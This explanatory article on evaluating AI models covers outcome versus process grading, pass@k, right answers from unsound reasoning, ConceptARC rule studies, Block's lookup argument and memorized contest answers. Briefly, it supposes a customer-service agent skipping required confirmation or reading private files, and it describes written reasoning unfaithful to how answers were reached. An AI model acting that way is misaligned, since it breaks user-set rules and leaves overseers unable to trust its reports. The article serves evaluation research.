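# Grading how an AI model reached a correct answer, and when an unusual solution path is evidence of insight

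## What a correct answer shows and what it leaves open

An evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) model gives the model a set of tasks and scores its output. Most of the models evaluated are large language models, which are programs that learn from very large amounts of text, reply in text, and can often run code or operate other software. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Many benchmarks use outcome grading, which scores only the final answer. Process grading scores the steps the model took, either as well as the final answer or instead of it.

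Outcome grading takes little work and gives a usable picture of what models can do. It is weaker when a model reaches the right answer by a route the graders did not expect or cannot follow. The model may have noticed something in the problem that the graders missed, or it may have guessed, remembered the answer from its training data, or bypassed the problem, and it gets the same score in each case.

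### Tasks with checkable results

Outcome grading needs outcome-verified tasks, meaning tasks whose results a person or a program can check without looking at how the model reached them.

The simplest kind of test has numerical answers. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a three-hour contest for strong high-school students run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), has 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a computer can mark a model's answer by comparing it with the correct one. The top scorers go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where they have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six problems, and a person has to read the proofs to mark them.

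A program is harder to mark than a number because many different programs do the same job. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with tests. One problem asks for a function that adds up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, counting from zero, so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12. A computer runs the model's function on several such lists and passes it if every output is right, without anyone reading the code.

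The third example, from *τ-bench* (2024) by Yao, Shinn and colleagues, is graded on the outcome of a conversation rather than on an answer in the ordinary sense. The model under test plays a shop's customer-service agent, and a second language model plays the customer. One customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both sums. When the conversation ends, a program compares the shop's database with the single correct final state, in which the return of the bottle is the only change. It also searches the agent's messages for the figures 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise. It may look up records in any order and word its replies as it likes.

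Models usually give different responses to the same task on different attempts, so evaluators often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts gives the correct final answer. Chen and colleagues estimate it by running n attempts, counting the c correct ones, and computing, for each problem,

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn from the n are all failures. With 2 correct attempts out of 10, pass@1 is 20% and pass@5 is already 78%. On HumanEval, Chen and colleagues' model Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. One success is enough, whatever produced it. That suits a programmer who can run the tests and keep the version that works. A shop needs an agent that succeeds every time, and for that Yao and colleagues introduced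 a stricter measure, the chance that all k attempts succeed. On the retail tasks the model GPT-4o managed about 61% on a single attempt but only about 25% on eight out of eight.

### Why tests came to check answers

The case for checking answers predates AI and began with doubts about human markers. In 1912, Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to 200 teachers. Brimi (2011) recounts in *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* that the marks for one paper could differ by 35 or 40 points. According to a review by Meadows and Billington, marks in mathematics varied even more, though Starch and Elliott had expected them to vary less. The two researchers attributed this partly to teachers who took marks off for untidy scripts. Training does not clearly solve the problem. When Brimi gave one essay to teachers who had all taken the same course in a marking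 system, the 73 who used a 100-point scale gave it marks ranging from 50 to 96.

Frederick Kelly, whose work led to the multiple-choice test, argued in a 1914 thesis that teachers' marks were too subjective and also that marking took too much of their time, according to Davidson's *A Short History of Standardised Tests*.

Both complaints apply to AI models, which can produce solutions far faster than experts can read them. MathArena, the mathematics evaluation platform described in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), keeps final-answer contests because a computer can verify the answers reliably and at scale. Proofs still need expert readers. Language models can act as judges, but they have biases, including a preference for their own output. Proof results are also harder to compare, because the platform's four proof contests have between six and twelve problems each, too few to rank models with any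 confidence. For customer-service agents, *Counsel* (2026), a dataset of agent tasks, likewise presents the check on the final database as an objective measurement that a program can make.

Some of the work saved in grading moves to preparing the tasks. Yao and colleagues had to write each customer's instructions so that only one final database was possible, and they ran every retail task more than 40 times with a model to find the ambiguous ones. They only had to do this work once per task, and grading after that takes almost no effort.

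Outcome grading is also often fairer to unusual solutions than the method it replaced. Earlier programming benchmarks compared the text of a model's program with a reference solution, one known to be correct, so a correct program written differently lost marks. When Chen and colleagues tried a standard text-similarity score on Codex's programs, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. Grading programs with tests does not favour the expected approach in this way.

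*Beyond Benchmarks* warns that benchmarks drift towards testing whatever is easy to mark. It also repeats a common criticism of final-answer tests, that models can learn to produce the correct answer without solving the problem.

### Right answers from wrong methods

A right answer can come from a bad method. A pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both 6s gets 1/4, which is correct because 64 is four times 16. But the same method turns 26/63 into 2/3, which is wrong because 26/63 is about 0.41.

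Mathematicians know the trick as anomalous cancellation, and Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*, call it a "mathematically inaccurate method". It is possible to say exactly when it works. Write the top number with digits a and c and the bottom number with digits c and b, so that the fraction is (10a + c)/(10c + b). Striking out c leaves a/b. The two are equal only if

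9ab = c(10a − b).

Both sides equal 36 for 16/64, but for 26/63 the left side is 54 and the right side is 102. Excluding trivial cases such as 22/22, 720 fractions of this form have no zeros, and the condition holds for four of them: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. An examiner who happened to set those four and checked only the answers would give the pupil full marks.

The pupil's 1/4 is a false positive, meaning a correct final answer that the grader counts as a success even though it comes from unsound reasoning. Reasoning is sound if each step follows from the problem and the steps before it. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the same fraction in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* to illustrate one type of false positive they found in a language model's mathematics.

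Service tasks also have false positives. The shop's rules in τ-bench require the agent to get the customer's confirmation before it issues a return. An agent that skips the confirmation leaves the database in the same state as one that gets it, and Yao and colleagues concede that full marks may be "necessary but not sufficient" for a successful conversation. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), a later work on testing such agents, notes that a single check on the end state also does not measure how efficient the agent was or how well it dealt with the customer.

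An answer can be right or wrong and the reasoning behind it sound or unsound, which makes four combinations. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, set them out for mathematics in much this way:

| | Sound reasoning | Unsound reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The model solved the problem | False positive, such as two errors that cancel out |
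| Wrong answer | A slip at the end, such as copying the wrong option or rounding badly | Ordinary failure |

Outcome grading checks only the final answer, so it gives the same credit to a sound solution and to a false positive, where faulty reasoning reaches the correct answer. It also gives a good derivation with a copying error no more credit than nonsense. The first problem is harder to fix. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, point out that anyone with the answers can filter out bad reasoning that ends in a wrong answer, but bad reasoning that ends in a right answer passes the same filter.

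Grading only final answers can hide differences in how soundly a model reasons. In one study, researchers trained a model on grade-school word problems in two ways, once using only the correctness of its final answers and once by having it imitate solutions written by people. The two versions got similar shares of the final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Human raters then read solutions with correct answers and found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the first version's and 11.4% of the second's. The raters disagreed a good deal, so the size of that gap is uncertain, but grading only the final answers could not have revealed it.

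Schools had the same difficulty long before. Erlwanger (1973), in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*, describes a twelve-year-old in a self-study programme in which an aide checked answers against a key and pupils needed 80% to move on. Benny was ahead of most of his class, and his teacher thought he was one of her best pupils. Conversations with him revealed that he converted fractions to decimals by adding the top to the bottom, so that 2/10 became 1.2. When he multiplied decimals, he placed the point by counting the decimal places in both numbers, which is the correct rule and gave him 3.2 for 8 × .4. But he also used that rule for addition, and got .07 for .3 + .4. He also lost marks for correct answers that were written differently in the key, such as 2/4 instead of 1/2.

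Erlwanger learned all this by asking Benny, who explained rules he really did use. When an evaluator asks a language model for its working, the evaluator gets written reasoning, which is the text the model produces on the way to its answer. The solution path is the series of steps by which the model actually reached the answer, whether or not it wrote them down. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in the survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* and warn that a fluent written trace can have no causal connection with the final answer. Written reasoning that does reflect what produced the answer is called faithful. Process grading usually means grading the written reasoning, since that is what graders can see, so the marks describe the solution path only to the extent that the text is faithful.

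### What an unusual path may be

Five broad explanations are possible when a model reaches a right answer by an unexpected path, and any of them could account for the single line "16/64 = 1/4".

- Insight: the solver understands when the cancellation works, checks the condition and then strikes out the sixes. Insight in this sense is a grasp of why a solution works that carries over to new cases, so this solver would also cancel in 26/65 and would refuse to in 26/63.
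- A legitimate shortcut: the solver uses a calculator in an exam that allows one. The method is reliable and within the rules, and it takes no particular understanding of fractions.
- Luck: the solver strikes out matching digits wherever they appear, and this happens to be one of the four fractions for which that works.
- Recall: the solver has met this well-known curiosity before and remembers the answer.
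- A cheat: the solver found the answer key.

The evaluator has to tell these explanations apart, and the answer alone is almost no help. More than one explanation can also apply to the same answer. For example, a model may reason properly for half a page, get stuck, and finish with an answer it memorized.

Judging a solution path by how strange it looks confuses three separate properties. A path is unusual if it differs from what the graders expected, which depends partly on how many solutions they thought of. It is opaque if the people reading it cannot follow it, though a better-informed reader might. It is unsound if its steps do not support its conclusion, whoever is reading. A program that solves a HumanEval problem in a way its examiners never considered can still be clear and correct, and a proof too long for any human to take in can still be valid at every line.

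Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 is the reverse case, because the method looks familiar and is easy to follow but is unsound. In a foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger repeats a story from Haim Shapira, who once simplified the fraction this way in front of a class of engineering students and heard no objection for more than a minute and a half.

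## Deciding whether the path matters for the claim being made

Since checking a solution path takes so much more work than checking an answer, an evaluator should settle early on what claim the score has to support. A correct answer might be evidence for any of these:

- The answer is right.
- The model has the ability that the task is supposed to test.
- The model will do well on new cases.
- People can leave the model to work unsupervised.

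If someone can check the answer directly, the path hardly matters for the claim that the answer is correct. The path matters more for the other claims, because they all go beyond this one answer.

### An answer that anyone can check

In October 2026 Claude, Anthropic's language model, solved an old puzzle about ECDSA, a standard for digital signatures. The standard uses elliptic curves, which are equations whose coefficients somebody has to choose. NIST, the US standards agency, adopted it in 2000 with a list of recommended curves. Many of them came with a "seed", a number that goes through a scrambling function to give one of the coefficients. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts that the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explaining them, which made some people suspect a hidden weakness. The best available explanation was that Jerry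 Solinas, a longtime NSA employee, had made them by scrambling a joke phrase like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

*Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the joke phrase, and that the model solved it in under 30 minutes. The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator, drand48, which somebody had started with the computer's clock time.

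Filippo Valsorda had offered a bounty for the answer three years earlier and wrote a separate program to check it. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) describes the short recipe. For the curve P-256, the generator starts with 871696354, the Unix timestamp for 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997. When its output is split into 20-byte blocks, the 1,842nd block is the seed that NIST published. Similar recipes give the seeds of P-192, P-224, P-384 and P-521.

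Coincidence is not a serious possibility. The years 1997 and 1998 contain about 63 million seconds, and each of the five seeds lies within 7,026 blocks of its starting point, so a search of that size covers about 4 × 10¹¹ blocks. A 20-byte seed has about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible values, so the chance that such a search would hit a given seed by accident is below one in 10³⁶.

This check doesn't involve Claude. The generator would produce the same seeds even if Claude had guessed the answer or remembered it from a web page.

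The recipe produces about twice as many valid seeds as NIST published, and Valsorda found no good explanation for why the others are missing. This gap gives little support to the theory of a hidden weakness, because the technique that critics had proposed needed about 2⁷⁰ seeds to choose from. Even an agency free to pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable candidates after it, would have had only about 2³⁰.

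The same episode is much weaker evidence that Claude is good at solving this kind of puzzle. To support that claim, an evaluator would want to know what led Claude to try the clock, how much the employee's wording helped, and how many similar puzzles Claude had failed to solve.

The path also matters more when the check on the answer is weak. A random guess on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time, and a program that passes a handful of tests may fail on other inputs. In such cases, sound reasoning is a reason to believe the answer. A mathematical proof is an extreme case because the written steps are the evidence that the theorem is true. But a reader or a computer can check those steps without knowing how the model found them.

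### Performance and competence

A claim that a model has an ability is a claim about what produces its answers. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the knowledge that underlies a capacity, from performance, what a person or system does when called on to use that capacity. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, illustrates it with a native English speaker who knows how to conjugate "swim" but says "I swimmed yesterday" by mistake. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, apply the distinction to language models to compare their capacities fairly with human ones.

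Performance can understate competence. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but Firestone points out that they stare longer at a puppet show in which an unsupported object floats. They seem to know that things fall but to lack the motor control to act on that knowledge.

Something similar happens with language models. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Willison (2026) quotes a prompt in which the researchers complain that the models tend to think the problem is impossible, "so they don't try", and need a lot of prompting. On a benchmark that allows one attempt and no encouragement, a model that gives up gets the same zero as a model that couldn't have solved the problem.

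Performance can overstate competence too, as Benny's marks did.

### Right grids from unintended rules

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for this kind of overstatement by asking models for the rule behind each answer. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 grid puzzles about 16 simple concepts such as "above and below" or "inside and outside". Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver must work out the change and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC is a simpler relative of ARC, a well-known test that AI companies often cite as a measure of abstract reasoning.

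The study covered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which were strong models in 2025 but are well behind the best models of late 2026. They received the grids either as text, with a number from 0 to 9 standing for each colour, or as images. In some runs they could also write and run programs in the language Python. The human results came from an earlier study in which people recruited online saw images only. These are the shares of output grids that were exactly right on a single attempt, with the models at a medium setting for reasoning effort:

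| Solver | Text | Text, with Python | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 75.6% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 60.4% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 55.0% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | – | 73.0% | – |

Judging by the text scores, o3 is slightly better than people at abstract reasoning, but judging by the image scores without Python, it can barely reason abstractly at all.

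The researchers then sorted the stated rules by hand into three classes. A "correct-intended" rule fits the example grids and uses the concept the puzzle's designers intended. A "correct-unintended" rule also fits the examples but relies on some other pattern. An "incorrect" rule does not fit the examples. The sorting took judgement, but when four people independently classified the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed about 85% of the time on average.

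In one puzzle, the solver must delete the top and bottom objects and keep those in between. A human participant and Claude both wrote roughly that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. That rule works on all the examples, so the researchers classed it as correct-unintended, but it gave the wrong output for the new grid. The third model, o3, proposed deleting all the smallest objects, which does not fit the examples.

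In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. o3 gave the intended rule, which is to return the middle element of the list. Claude's rule was to return the second smallest of the values that appear least often, and Gemini's was very similar. Claude's rule fits the examples and gives the right answer on the test grid, but it could go wrong on other inputs. Suppose the input is a row of three colours numbered 2, 5 and 8. The middle colour is 5, which is also the second smallest number. If the row is rearranged as 5, 2, 8, the middle colour is 2, but the rule still returns 5.

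In the runs with text and Python, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was either unintended (21%) or incorrect (6%). The combined figure was about the same for Gemini, 19% for Claude and 7% for people.

But when the puzzles were shown as images, o3 with Python stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them and produced the right grid for only 29.2%. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5% and 5.8%. The models often misread the size of the grid or the position of an object, so someone who looked only at the output would have underrated their grasp of the concepts.

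*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons*, a workshop paper, also reports mismatches between answers and reasoning. One model attempted 160 ConceptARC tasks three times each, and a second model judged the reasoning separately from the answer. In 38% of the 480 evaluations, either a correct answer followed from flawed reasoning or a wrong answer followed from sound reasoning. Because this figure combines both kinds of mismatch, it is not comparable with the 27% for o3. It also depends on one model's judgement of another's written reasoning.

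Beger and colleagues avoid calling the unintended rules wrong. The rules do describe the examples, and finding a numerical pattern that the designers overlooked is a kind of ability. All of o3's successes support the claim that it can solve grid puzzles written as numbers, but about a quarter of them do not support the claim that it reasons with the concepts people use.

This evidence is a limited guide to any single answer. Each model stated its rule as part of its reply, so the rule is not a direct record of the solution path. The researchers found that the rules matched the output grids more than 90% of the time, which makes the rules more believable, but a model could still write a rule to fit a grid it had reached in some other way. The rules also varied between attempts. When each model tried 48 of the test grids three times, its rule fell into the same class on all three attempts in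 only about 55% of cases, although the overall share of each class stayed stable. An evaluator can therefore say how often a model uses unintended rules, but one odd rule on one puzzle shows little about how the model usually solves it.

### Predicting new cases

The path matters for the claim that a model will do well on new cases, because rules that give the same answers on every case so far can give different answers on the next one. The ConceptARC results can be used to measure this, since intended and unintended rules both fit the examples and the test grid is new.

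The percentages that Beger and colleagues published imply that o3, with text and Python, got the test grid right about 96% of the time when it stated an intended rule, but only about 55% of the time when it stated an unintended one. The corresponding figures are 95% and 54% for Gemini, and 77% and 36% for Claude. Part of the gap may come from harder puzzles, which could make a model more likely both to miss the intended concept and to draw the grid incorrectly. Still, an evaluator who had seen only the rules would have predicted whether the test grid was right much better than one who knew only that the rules fitted the examples.

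Adding a few more test grids does not always expose a bad rule. One group of puzzles shows shapes stacked on top of each other, and the solver has to identify the one at the bottom. Claude instead picked the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of its cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them. The other shapes hide parts of the bottom one, so it tends to have gaps. Claude's rule works on the puzzle's examples and would also work on its other test grids. But it would fail on a very similar puzzle in which the bottom shape was not the least dense, and someone who read the rule could predict that without having such a puzzle.

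Changing a puzzle's form can also reveal that a model depends on an unintended pattern. In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". The digits only name colours, so the puzzles stayed the same. On the original ARC, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 fell from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. On a harder successor to ARC, it fell from about 23% to between 13% and 17%. The researchers infer that training on ARC puzzles had fitted the model too closely to the numerical format.

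This experiment checked only final answers, and in many situations that is enough. An evaluator who can draw test cases at random from those the model will face in use can estimate how often it will fail without reading its reasoning. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, so after 300 cases without a failure, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

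The method requires many test cases when failures must be very rare. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 cases without a failure. The estimate also applies only to cases like those in the sample, and people often want to use a model on something that did not exist when they tested it. Evidence about the path is most useful in these two situations because it can show, before conditions change, which of them a success depended on.

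### Leaving the model unsupervised

The forecasts above matter more when a model works alone, because an error on an unfamiliar case can do damage before anyone sees it. Beger and colleagues accept that unhumanlike reasoning is sometimes desirable, for example when a system looks for new patterns in protein sequences. But they argue that models that work with people need to grasp human concepts so that they can generalize and explain themselves in terms people understand. That would also help someone who delegates work to a model, because it is hard to know when to step in if the model's successes depend on an unknown pattern.

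The evaluator may also have to judge the path itself, regardless of what it predicts. The τ-bench agent that skips the customer's confirmation has broken a rule, and so would an agent that read private files on the way to a correct answer. An evaluator who checks only final states can't tell whether an agent avoids such conduct, however many of those states are correct.

How much of the path an evaluator needs to examine depends on what checks follow. A model that proposes origins for elliptic-curve seeds can safely run unattended overnight if a program tests every proposal and the model has no access to anything else, because a wrong proposal would only waste some computing time. An agent that sends payments needs much closer study, since a later check may find a mistake only after the money is gone.

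### Block's lookup machine

So far, the path has mattered because of its connection to something else, such as a future failure or a broken rule. In a well-known argument, the philosopher Ned Block claimed that it also matters for whether behaviour is intelligent at all, even if the behaviour is perfect (*Psychologism and Behaviorism*, 1981).

Block argues against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first puts the idea in its strongest form, that being intelligent, at least in conversation, means having the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he argues, no intelligence.

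Block imagines a machine that stores every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one party always replies sensibly. A large team of programmers writes the list, which is huge but finite because a typist can produce only so much text in an hour. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. It repeats the search after each new remark. Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though its replies are always sensible, because the programmers thought of every reply in advance. Two systems can therefore behave equally well while only one of them is intelligent, and the difference lies in how they produce the behaviour.

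Block denies that this is prejudice in favour of human brains. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians unintelligent if they behaved like us but their minds worked differently. His argument rules out only one kind of process.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block roughly estimates that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences, so an hour's conversation of 100 sentences could go 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that his argument is about what the word "intelligence" means, and for that the machine only has to be logically possible. Some AI researchers might require an intelligent system to avoid such an explosion in the number of possibilities, but Block answers that a condition on how the system works concedes his point.

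This is a good reply in a debate about a definition, but what somebody could build matters a great deal to an evaluator. Nobody could build Block's machine to hold conversations, so sensible replies over a long and unpredictable exchange are good evidence against pure lookup. A fixed benchmark, however, is small enough that a lookup table for it is easy to build. A table of 164 programs would get full marks on HumanEval, and a table of 15 numbers would do the same on a past AIME paper.

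Another reply is that reliability is enough. Block quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who held that a robot that behaved like a speaker of a language would deserve the same credit for knowing it as a human speaker, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different. Many practical users would go further and say they do not care about credit. A shop owner, for example, wants returns handled properly and has no interest in whether the agent thinks.

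The reply is correct for that purpose, and Block's argument does not count against it. His machine gives a sensible answer to every remark that anyone could type in an hour, so a person who wanted an hour of sensible conversation would have no reason to complain. But Block can stipulate this reliability, whereas an evaluator has to infer it from a sample of behaviour. The process that produced the behaviour is evidence for that inference, even if it has no importance of its own.

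One of Block's examples shows how easy it is to confuse the two issues. Jones, an ordinary player, plays chess against two grandmasters at once, with the black pieces against one and the white pieces against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. His moves are brilliant, and he is certain to score one point out of two, because the two games are the same. Block uses the case to show that good performance can come from someone else's intelligence. But much of the reason not to be impressed is that Jones would be helpless if one of the grandmasters left. Someone who knew his method could predict that failure, and Dummett could also accept this as a reason to care about the path.

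Block's argument is less useful for judging the ConceptARC rules. He says that his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires, and suggests that this richness might involve abstract principles of learning and problem solving, though he wishes he could say more. A model that sorts shapes by size and then by colour number is not looking up a stored reply, since it found the pattern in the puzzle in front of it. So the argument shows that some processes would disqualify a system, but it doesn't settle whether this one should.

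### The charge of a double standard

People also get right answers by bad methods, so it may be unfair to inspect machines' reasoning more strictly than people's. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, Buckner argues that researchers have been very sceptical about the performance of artificial systems but have given little thought to how they choose and score the human performance they compare it with. He calls the resulting bias "anthropofabulation", which means judging nonhumans against an inflated idea of what humans can do.

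Firestone also asks researchers to make comparisons between people and machines "species-fair" by matching or allowing for the limits on each side. For example, some image-recognition systems confidently label patterns of visual noise as everyday objects, such as a crossword puzzle. These labels look absurd to a person who can describe the pattern freely, but the machine has to choose from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone gave people a similarly restricted choice, the participants agreed with the machine more often than they would have by chance.

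Machines sometimes do worse than people even when the comparison is fair. Nine image-recognition networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone considered explanations that would make the comparison unfair, such as sharper human eyesight or a restricted choice of answers, and concluded that none of them accounted for the gap.

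The ConceptARC study is open to part of this criticism. Its standard scoring rejected grids in the wrong format, and when Beger and colleagues accepted other formats, Claude's score on text without Python rose from 60.2% to 72.5%. The comparison of rules is also uneven, because the models saw numbers while the people saw colours. Only the models could notice that one colour had a higher number than another, and nobody has tested whether people would use the same shortcuts if they saw the numbers. The researchers acknowledge this and reply that they are disputing only the inference from high scores on the numerical version to humanlike reasoning. That inference is unsafe whatever people would do with the numbers.

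Some evidence suggests that the format is not the whole explanation. With images and Python, 30% of o3's correct grids still came with an unintended or incorrect rule. This is only a partial test, because the model could use Python to turn the image back into numbers.

The human figure of 7% is also uncertain, because Beger and colleagues could not classify the rules for about 19% of the correct human grids, where participants had written nothing usable. Excluding those grids raises the share of unintended or incorrect rules to 9%. If all of them were based on such rules, which seems unlikely, the share would be 26%, almost the same as for o3. The study suggests that people probably use the intended concepts more often than these models did, but a firm estimate of the difference would need better human data.

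The double-standard objection is therefore strong against claims that compare models with people, such as the claim that a model lacks an ability people have. It is much weaker against claims about whether a model will work. A rule that fails whenever the colours change places fails just as often when people use it. Benny's teacher would still have needed to know how he added decimals, even if half the class did it the same way.

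## Ruling out guesses, recall and lucky errors

Unsound reasoning can end in a right answer in several ways, and some are much worse than others. Mang and colleagues sorted them by hand. They took a small open model, Qwen3-4B, trained it by rewarding right final answers, and had it attempt 170 contest problems four times each. Four annotators with advanced training in mathematics read the solutions and sorted the flaws behind right answers into six categories. These are the categories, with the number of cases and an example of each:

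- Inductive overgeneralization (21): the model sees that n² + n is even for n = 1, 2 and 3 and concludes that it always is. This is true, but three cases do not prove it.
- Outcome irrelevance (15): the model finds x = −5 instead of x = 5, but the question asks only for |x|.
- Neglected operational preconditions (34): the model divides by x without checking that x is not zero. It turns out that x = 2.
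- Unverified assumptions (18): the model assumes that a triangle is equilateral in order to find the largest possible area, and the largest triangle happens to be equilateral.
- Numerical coincidence (22): the model calculates a probability as 9/20 when it should be 7/22. The question asks for the top and bottom numbers added together, which is 29 either way.
- Miracle steps (21): the model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and writes the correct value, 73, on the next line.

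These flaws are not equally serious. In one problem, a point goes through the same three steps six times: a reflection in the x-axis, a move 2 units up and a reflection in the y-axis. It ends at (−7, −1), and the solver must find where it started. In one solution, the model counted each step as a whole round, so it undid only two rounds instead of six. The answer was still right because every two rounds return a point to where it was, but the model never noticed this. In another solution, the model noticed the pattern and deduced the answer correctly, but miscalculated one point while checking the result. Mang and colleagues count both as false positives, though only the first gives much reason to doubt that the model could solve the problem.

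### Answers available without reasoning

In a miracle step, the correct value has no source in the working. To test whether the model could produce answers without working, Mang and colleagues made it answer immediately and searched for its 64 most probable answers. These included the correct answer for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark. The figure was 83% for problems with miracle steps and 63% for problems with other kinds of false positive.

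The researchers think the model had probably memorized some of the answers from its training data, and they consider three other explanations. The problems might be easy, but on the harder benchmarks the model solved fewer than 20% at the first attempt, even with reasoning. The model might be guessing from a narrow range, but 64 different guesses among the AIME's 1,000 possible answers would include the right one only 6.4% of the time. It might also be using cues in the question to roughly estimate the answer, but the researchers point out that the candidates were widely spread and that the model did comparably well on OlympiadBench, where many answers are formulas.

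These arguments rule out blind guessing, but they are weaker against the possibility that the model does part of the calculation without writing it down. For a problem whose answer is 809, the candidates included 807, 808 and 810 as well as 675 and 1350. An almost finished calculation would explain the near misses at least as well as recall would. The success rates on the four benchmarks also differ by more than a factor of two, so it is hard to argue from their similarity. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that the link with memorization is only a correlation. All four benchmarks are older than the model, so running the same probe on newer problems would be a better test.

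The probe does show that the model often has access to the right answer before it writes any reasoning. Whether the model recalled the answer or calculated it without writing the steps, the written derivation may have contributed little to the result.

### How often it happens

Mang and colleagues also gave 32 questions to four leading models of 2025. Annotators found flawed reasoning behind 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. The researchers had selected the questions to provoke such errors. The small model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. The counts therefore don't show how often the four models make these errors in general. o4-mini tended to leave out steps, which may have raised its count.

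Two studies that did not select questions this way got very different results. *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, on 146 competition problems with definite answers. The models got 117 right, but mathematics graduate students judged the reasoning sound in 49.6% of those. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the answer and the reasoning were almost always both right or both wrong on MATH-500, a set of 500 contest problems that strong models find fairly easy.

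Difficulty explains much of the gap. Suppose a model solves a problem soundly 80% of the time and stumbles on the right answer another 5% of the time. About 6% of its right answers are then flawed. If it can solve a harder problem soundly only 5% of the time, the same rate of lucky errors makes half of its right answers flawed. Human annotators found a pattern of this kind in both studies that used them:

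| Study | Problems | Right answers | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mang and colleagues | MATH-500 | 316 | 44 (14%) |
| | AIME 2024 | 71 | 29 (41%) |
| | AMC 2023, an easier contest than the AIME | 236 | 107 (45%) |
| | OlympiadBench | 236 | 124 (53%) |
| Guo and colleagues | Online collection of school olympiad problems | 52 | 22 (42%) |
| | Chinese olympiad, preliminary round | 52 | 24 (46%) |
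| | International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 13 | 13 (100%) |

The figures from Mang and colleagues combine two versions of their small model. The same people judged all four sets, so a change of judge or standard cannot explain the rise from 14% to 53%.

But 14% is well above "almost never", so difficulty is not the whole explanation. For MATH-500, Wang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of human judges to compare each solution with a reference solution. A language model is not always a lenient judge, though. When Mang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a description of the six kinds of flaw, it caught all 44 flawed MATH-500 solutions and also rejected 50 that the annotators had accepted. The judge's instructions may therefore matter as much as the choice of judge.

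The studies also set different standards of rigour. Guo and colleagues reject a solution if even one step is unsound. If a model gets each step right 96.6% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-step solution passes only half the time. That standard is appropriate for a proof but severe for a contest where the answer is a number, since a good student there might spot a pattern, check it a few times and move on.

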